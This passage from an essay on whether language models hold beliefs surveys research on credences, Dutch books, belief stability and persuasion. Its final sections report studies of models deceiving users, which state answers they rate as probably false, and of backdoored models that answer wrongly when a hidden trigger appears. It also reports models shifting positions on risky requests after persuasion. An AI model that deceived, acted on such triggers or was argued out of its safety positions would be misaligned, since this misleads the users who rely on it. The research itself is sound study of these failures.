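This result supports using verbalised confidence with strong models, at least for questions like these, where the evidence is in the prompt. It may not apply to recalling facts such as a country's capital. All the prompts told the model to reason before answering, so a strong model offered the bet might write down an estimate of 15%, compare it with 20% and decline. Its answers would be consistent because it works out a similar estimate each time, not because it has a stored opinion about the patient. An interpretationist could still call the estimate a belief, but an experimenter looking for a fixed credence in the network might not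 find one.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimate depends on its reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then stated a probability five times after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case. Probabilities stated after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions made after another, but not as well as probabilities stated after the same reasoning as the decision. So conversations with the same model tend to start from similar degrees of belief and then diverge.

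### Graded belief without outright belief

None of this establishes that a model believes anything outright. A model that puts a patient's risk at 8% should screen her if the instructed threshold is 5%, but it needn't believe that she is ill. The probability at which it answers "yes" changes with the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how probable a model must consider something to believe it. The results are compatible with the Lockean thesis, weak belief and the view that models have only degrees of belief.

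The experiment also didn't test what happens when a prompt removes an alternative, since each fact had only two possible answers and every prompt left both open. Because both stayed open, the framing effects in weaker models are harder to justify. Clarke's point about offered bets doesn't justify them, because a model that already puts the risk at 15% isn't ignoring either possibility.

### Whether separate answers can be exploited

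Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system that chooses its answers by predicting text will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose a model is unsure which of three forecasts of a horse race is right, and its probability for each answer matches how likely it considers the corresponding forecast:

| Forecast | Probability that it is right | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
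|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

An experimenter asks about each outcome in a separate conversation, and the model always gives its most probable answer. It gives 30% for A and 40% for B, following forecast 1. For "A or B" it gives 30%, the figure in forecasts 2 and 3, which have a combined probability of 0.6. It should then accept an offer to buy a ticket worth $100 if A wins for $30, buy a similar ticket on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. It pays $70 and receives $30. If A or B wins, it collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither wins, no ticket pays out, so it loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

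A person with the same doubts could average the forecasts, weighting each by its probability. She would get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for A or B, which are consistent. Random sampling wouldn't make the model consistent, because it would then draw on different forecasts at different times. Goldstein constructs a similar case in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a small amount for each exchange until it had the option it started with.

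Defenders of weak belief might accept that a model's best guesses about different questions can conflict, as with James Bond in London and Germany. Goldstein replies that theories of weak belief are about what we may think and say, and don't make it rational to accept a guaranteed loss.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the model's probabilities for its answers match the chances that the forecasts are right. A model that reasons first, or that developers have rewarded for betting well, could put nearly all its probability on the answer "21%", although none of the three forecasts gives that figure for A. Goldstein accepts that a model with rational outputs would need token probabilities that break this assumption, and he warns that those probabilities may be less accurate as a result. But chat training already has a similar effect. The argument is so more convincing for a system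 that answers directly from text prediction than for one that calculates before it bets.

He also denies that we can treat a model's lapses as noise around a basically rational pattern, since the token probabilities fully explain them. Smolin and Wilder do treat variation as noise around one number, and their predictions succeed for strong models. Both could be partly right, because an agent can be predictable and still open to exploitation. If a model priced the three tickets at $22, $26 and $45, its prices would be close to the coherent figures, but it would still lose $3 for certain. Failures of additivity in Jev and other systems show that real models give exploitable answers. How much someone could gain from them depends on the size of the errors, which Goldstein's proof doesn't measure.

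Goldstein considers the response that each conversation creates its own agent, which can be coherent even if the network isn't. Within one conversation, a model that has already answered 30% for A and 40% for B can use those answers to give 70% for "A or B". But if the first answer was a random draw, later consistency shows only that the agent's answers fit its earlier ones. An experimenter would have to ask in separate conversations to learn whether the first answer reflected a settled credence.

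### Diagnoses that go beyond the stated probability

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the models had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four sets of cases covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

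Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% probability of being ill, and only one of them is. If the 30% sums up everything the model learned about their condition, it should be equally likely to diagnose either patient. If it diagnoses the ill patient more often, its decisions draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of system and condition failed this test, but in nine of them, knowing whether a patient was ill reduced the error in predicting the model's decisions by less than 5%. The largest reduction was 23%, for DeepSeek on fever. For GPT-5 on heart disease, the reduction was 16% with minimal reasoning and 4% with high reasoning.

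The choice between "yes" and "no" was more orderly. In 15 of the 16 combinations, a higher stated probability never made "yes" significantly less likely. The exception was Llama on diabetes. Choices that involved deferring broke the expected pattern more often, but the test for those choices assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Jev violated. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no significant violation anywhere.

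These results look worse than Smolin and Wilder's, partly because the test treats each stated figure as the model's exact credence. The figures had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 across repetitions. A model with a steady credence of 0.30 might state 0.20 in one conversation and make a diagnosis that reflects 0.30 in the other. It would then fail the test because its report was noisy, even though its degree of belief was consistent. Smolin and Wilder allow for such noise by inferring *z* from many answers. They found that a capable model's decisions carried little information about the truth beyond *z*. Their strongest models were also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

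Noise can't explain all the failures. Yamin and colleagues told the models that a particular formula would be used to score their probabilities, which shouldn't affect what they believe about a patient. Llama's probabilities typically moved by about 0.22, more than twice their ordinary variation, while those of GPT-5 with high reasoning moved no more than usual. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way shifted the answers of all four, by 0.14 to 0.27 on average. The possible diagnoses stayed the same throughout, so removing an alternative can't explain these shifts. The Bayesian instruction may have led the models to weigh the evidence differently, in which case their probabilities depend on how they reason as well as on the patient.

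### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

A model can also misreport why it made a decision. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two invented drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on each of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all four. The experimenters used 400 such problems for each topic to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. They then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems and to identify the attribute that most favoured each predicted choice.

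The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, about 11 percentage points better than a rule that weighted all attributes equally. But the attribute the model named as most important was the most important one according to the weights only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches are minor, because two attributes can matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was furthest ahead, the mismatch rate was 11%, compared with 42% where the lead was smallest.

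Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute that the weights identified differed from the one that the model named, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt to see which mattered. Removing the one that the weights identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the one that the model named changed it in 36%. The models' stated reasons weren't arbitrary, though. When the experimenters replaced one of a drug's attributes with the thickness of the border on its label, the models almost never named border thickness.

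Freedman and Toni call the pattern behind these choices "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists of surface dispositions. The prompt states every fact about the drugs, so the pattern is closer to a set of priorities than to a belief that something is true. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the success of stated probabilities. A doctor can accurately report that she is 70% sure of a diagnosis and be wrong about which symptom persuaded her. Model strength seems to matter here too. With reasoning on, GPT-5 mini named the matching attribute 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the theme, and the much weaker Ministral 14B did so 42% to 46% of the time.

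### Beliefs that stay probable

A single number can describe a model's confidence at one moment, but not how easily another consideration would change that confidence. Leitgeb's stability theory treats resistance to such change as part of belief. On this theory, a person believes something only if its probability stays above a threshold given any claim she doesn't disbelieve.

With a threshold of 0.5, a model with credences of 0.40 in Canberra, 0.35 in Sydney and 0.25 in other cities can't believe that the capital is Canberra, but it can believe that the capital is Canberra or Sydney, which has a probability of 0.75. If the model supposes that the capital isn't Canberra, that probability falls to 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58, which is still above the threshold. Supposing that it isn't Sydney gives 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62. The probability needn't stay above the threshold on the supposition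 that the capital is neither city, because a model that believes it is one of the two disbelieves that supposition.

The theory also deals with the lottery. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, but it falls to 0.5 if you suppose that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins. On this theory, you therefore don't believe that ticket 1 will lose unless you have already ruled that possibility out.

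Whether a belief is stable depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the model also considers how a fair coin will land. Its belief then has to remain stable given that either the capital is Sydney and the coin lands heads, or the capital is neither city. Given that, the probability of Canberra or Sydney is 0.175 / 0.425, or about 0.41, so the belief is no longer stable, even though the coin is irrelevant to the capital and no credence about the capital has changed. On the stability theory, as on sensitivism, outright belief can therefore depend on which distinctions are considered, but the stability theory doesn't require the credences themselves to shift.

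Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this theory into a measurement. They trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither, using statements about invented entities as examples of "neither", such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They counted the model as believing a statement if the probe rated "true" highest, and as suspending judgement if it rated "neither" highest. They then combined each believed statement *P* with every other statement *x* that the model didn't disbelieve, in the form "Given *x*, *P*", and used another probe to estimate how true the result was. A belief's stability is the share of these combinations in which the estimate stays above the threshold, so a belief that does so in 880 of 1,000 combinations has a stability of 0.88.

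The threshold was the lowest rating for "true" among the statements that counted as beliefs. With three categories, the highest rating can be barely above one-third, so the threshold can be too. A claim can then count as surviving even when the probe rates it more likely to be false than true. This requirement is much weaker than the one in Leitgeb's theory with a threshold of one-half or more.

Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. By itself, the probe's rating of a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, given how strongly the models supported them. This shared pattern rules out purely random error, but it could come from the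 wording of the statements or from the probing method.

A low score is hard to interpret. Most combinations probably join unrelated facts, and learning that Surat is in India shouldn't make a coherent believer less sure that Oslo is in Norway. If the rating falls in such a case, the probe may be rating an odd sentence badly. Dies and colleagues checked whether the ratings for two statements and their combination could all come from one set of probabilities. For any model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs passed this test exactly, though the ratings typically needed only small adjustments to pass. Estimating the same conditional probabilities a second way moved most stability scores towards 1, so the scores are more useful for comparing beliefs than as absolute values.

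To test whether stability predicts behaviour, researchers paired beliefs with similar ratings but different stability. A model judged each statement true or false and then faced three challenges from a user who disagreed. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more on the less stable beliefs. The differences were typically 0.01 to 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11 and was entirely negative in one. The measure counts a rise in confidence as movement, so it doesn't show how often models gave in. The consistent direction suggests that stability is related to how models respond to disagreement, but it is so far a poor predictor of what a particular model will do.

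### When the conversation gets longer

Larger changes appear when a model spends a long time on a topic. In Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, models answered a question, then debated the topic, faced persuasion, read long texts or did research, and finally answered the question again. The experimenters also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. These are some of the shares of answers and actions that changed sides:

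| Model and activity | Stated position | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. Many of the requests were probably borderline, because the experimenters had selected ones that one model accepted and another refused. The reading and research were about political questions such as gun control. Answers can change between runs by chance, but GPT-5's stated positions changed only 1.7% of the time after research, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5% rate of change after reading.

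When models faced persuasion, their stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. If a single degree of belief determined both, they would normally change together. Geng and colleagues suggest that actions also depend on the demands of the task and on safety constraints, which would let one change without the other. Smolin and Wilder succeeded in using one number to predict single decisions about cases that didn't change, but their results don't show whether the same number would still predict a model's actions after ten rounds of argument.

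A new argument can be a good reason to change one's mind, so these shifts aren't automatically inconsistent. A sensitivist could add that a debate brings new possibilities into consideration. If so, mentioning those possibilities in a neutral prompt should have much the same effect. If only the arguments changed the model's answer, the model was probably responding to them as evidence or giving in to a persistent opponent.

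### Statements under pressure

Tests for lying need to distinguish a model that has changed its mind from one that misreports what it believes. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Richard Ren and colleagues, first uses neutral questions to elicit what a model takes to be true. In another conversation, the benchmark gives the model a reason to say something else, for instance by making it a company's publicist. If the model's statement contradicts the belief from the neutral conversation, MASK counts it as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. As Smolin and Wilder point out, this presupposes that models have beliefs we can elicit. Their results support this assumption for strong models, but only for degrees of belief about the answers to yes-or-no questions.

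A model that gives different answers in two contexts may also have different beliefs in them. Suppose a model says Australia's capital is "Canberra" when asked neutrally and "Sydney" when working for Sydney's tourist board. A sensitivist might claim that, in the tourist board role, the model ignored the possibility that the capital is Canberra and so believed its answer. This claim isn't very plausible, because promoting Sydney doesn't rule out Canberra, but two answers from separate conversations can't refute it.

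In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models give two ratings along with each answer, in the same conversation. The first, which they call belief, was how likely the answer was to be correct. The second, which they call commitment, was how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true. A model that answered "Sydney" with a belief of 0.15 and a commitment of 0.75 would have a gap of 0.60. They tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on MASK and two other sets of scenarios. Another model read each answer and the reasoning behind it, compared them with the correct answer and flagged attempts to mislead.

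When the instructions asked for a false answer, the models' belief ratings fell more than their commitment ratings. In one set of scenarios, asking Qwen for a plain falsehood lowered its belief rating by 0.81 on average. Some models also showed a gap under neutral instructions, where the monitor flagged 8% to 27% of answers to the MASK questions and 11% to 57% of answers in a set of scenarios with conflicting motives. Commitment matters to users, since in 78% of comparisons human readers said they would be more likely to follow the deceptive answer with the higher commitment rating.

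A model that rates an answer at 0.15 for truth and 0.75 for defensibility may be correct on both counts, just as a barrister can think her client's story is probably false and still know that she could defend it well. But presenting "Sydney" to the user as true conflicts with rating it as probably false. If a model can take responsibility for anything, then on a commitment account of assertion it has taken responsibility for a claim it doesn't believe.

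A model told to give a wrong answer might report low belief in that answer as part of playing the role. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed selected answers to the same model in a fresh conversation, with the question but without the original instruction or ratings. The belief ratings stayed low, so the instruction can't fully explain them.

The ratings from the two conversations make it much harder to excuse the answer by its context. If the tourist-board role had led the model to ignore Canberra, it should have rated "Sydney" high in that conversation and low in the fresh one. Low ratings in both suggest that the model treated the answer as doubtful all along. Any request for a rating raises doubts, which could explain a drop from certainty to 0.80, but a rating of 0.15 means that the model considers its answer probably false. A fresh conversation still can't show what caused the original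 answer, because a model may make a mistake sincerely and recognise it when reading it later.

Low ratings distinguished deceptive answers from others well, scoring up to 0.99 when the instructions asked for falsehood and up to 0.89 when they didn't (guessing would score 0.5). The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name or a morning timestamp, because they rated their false answers as very likely to be true. A timestamp neither provides evidence about the fact in question nor changes which possibilities are live, so it wouldn't justify the high ratings. An experimenter could test whether such a model has come to believe the falsehood or only endorses it after the trigger by having it rate the same answer in a new conversation without the trigger.
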